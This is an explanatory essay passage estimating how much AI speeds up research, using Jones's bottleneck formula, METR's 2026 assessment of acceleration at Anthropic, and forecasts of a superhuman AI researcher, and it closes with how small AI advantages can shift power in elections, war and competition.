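A lab can do better by moving money from the work that AI has made cheap to the work that is still slow. If analysis and experiments each took half the budget originally, Jones's formula gives a speed-up of 3.3 after this shift, with a maximum of four. The lab would spend 9% of its budget on analysis and nearly twice as much as before on experiments. This works only if money can buy more of the slow work, as it does when a lab hires more technicians. Extra money can't make a five-year clinical trial finish in three years.

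AI can also take over more tasks. The table applies Jones's formula to a field where machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of spending. It assumes that money can move freely and that bottlenecks are about as strong as in the median scientific field. The estimate of bottleneck strength comes from a study of research teams, so it may not apply exactly to machines.

| Share of people's current tasks that machines take over | Speed of research if machines become 10 times as productive | If they become infinitely productive |
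|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 80% | 9.6 times | 56 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 225 times |

AI that does 80% of researchers' tasks ten times as productively as people speeds up research slightly more than infinitely productive AI that does half of them. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Jones expects the largest speed-ups in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and much smaller ones in drug development or particle physics. These are initial speed-ups, and they would shrink if discoveries became harder to make.

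Jones argues that bottlenecks are strong, using an example from economics. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding has not advanced nearly as fast. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and drug development, because most of its tasks happen on a computer, but researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes time and scarce chips.

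### Has AI research already sped up?

The best public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

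The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a jump at one model, with no other change in pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up.

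METR's assessment is good evidence that AI abilities are rising faster than before at one leading company. It can't show that they will keep accelerating, and it relies on test scores, which may not translate into better decisions on a farm or in a clinic. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The assessment also suggests that bottlenecks are already substantial. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so researchers must be finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. If their labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of that,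 or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

A tenfold speed-up in labor has thus produced only about a twofold speed-up in progress. The effect of another tenfold speed-up would depend on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. The table compares Cotra's rule, in which a lab can always partly make up for scarce experiments by thinking more, with the 100-day project, in which half the work has to wait for experiments.

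| Speed-up in researchers' work | Faster discovery under Cotra's rule | Faster discovery if half the work must wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |

Both rules roughly fit the progress so far, but they imply very different takeoffs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyzed data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024, but one version of their analysis implied that labor can readily replace computing power and another that it can't. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace, since even a k of 0.5 eventually doubles the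 total.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the steeper takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

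METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculates that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in its most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. It then projected the trend using several methods, whose central dates for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from METR's figure, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

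The group's forecasting record is also a reason for some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The November forecast helps show how soon AI research could be automated if recent trends continue, but it is not evidence that farms, hospitals or trucking companies would change equally fast.

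### A small edge can decide a contest

Power can shift a lot even when total output grows only a little, because power depends on who wins rather than on how much everyone produces. Suppose a candidate has 49% of the vote and an AI persuades one in 50 of the opponent's supporters to switch. The candidate now has just over 50% and wins the office, with no change in the country's output.

War can magnify an advantage in a similar way. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in which each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number and skill of the enemy soldiers still fighting. In this model, two equally skilled armies of 1,000 that fight to the end destroy each other, but if one army's soldiers are 10% more effective, it wipes out the other and has about 300 left. Real battles don't follow the model exactly, because armies retreat and terrain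 and luck matter.

In chess, a program that chooses slightly better moves than its opponent wins nearly every game. Similarly, a company or government whose AI made slightly better decisions than its rivals' could gain a lot of power while GDP hardly changed. Evidence that experts lose only a few percent to bad decisions is therefore some reason to expect modest growth from better judgment, but little reason to expect the balance of power to stay the same.

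Better judgment doesn't guarantee victory, however. Rivals may get equally good AI before the contest is over, and they may have more resources. In Lanchester's model, the less skilled army could cancel the other's 10% advantage by bringing 5% more soldiers.
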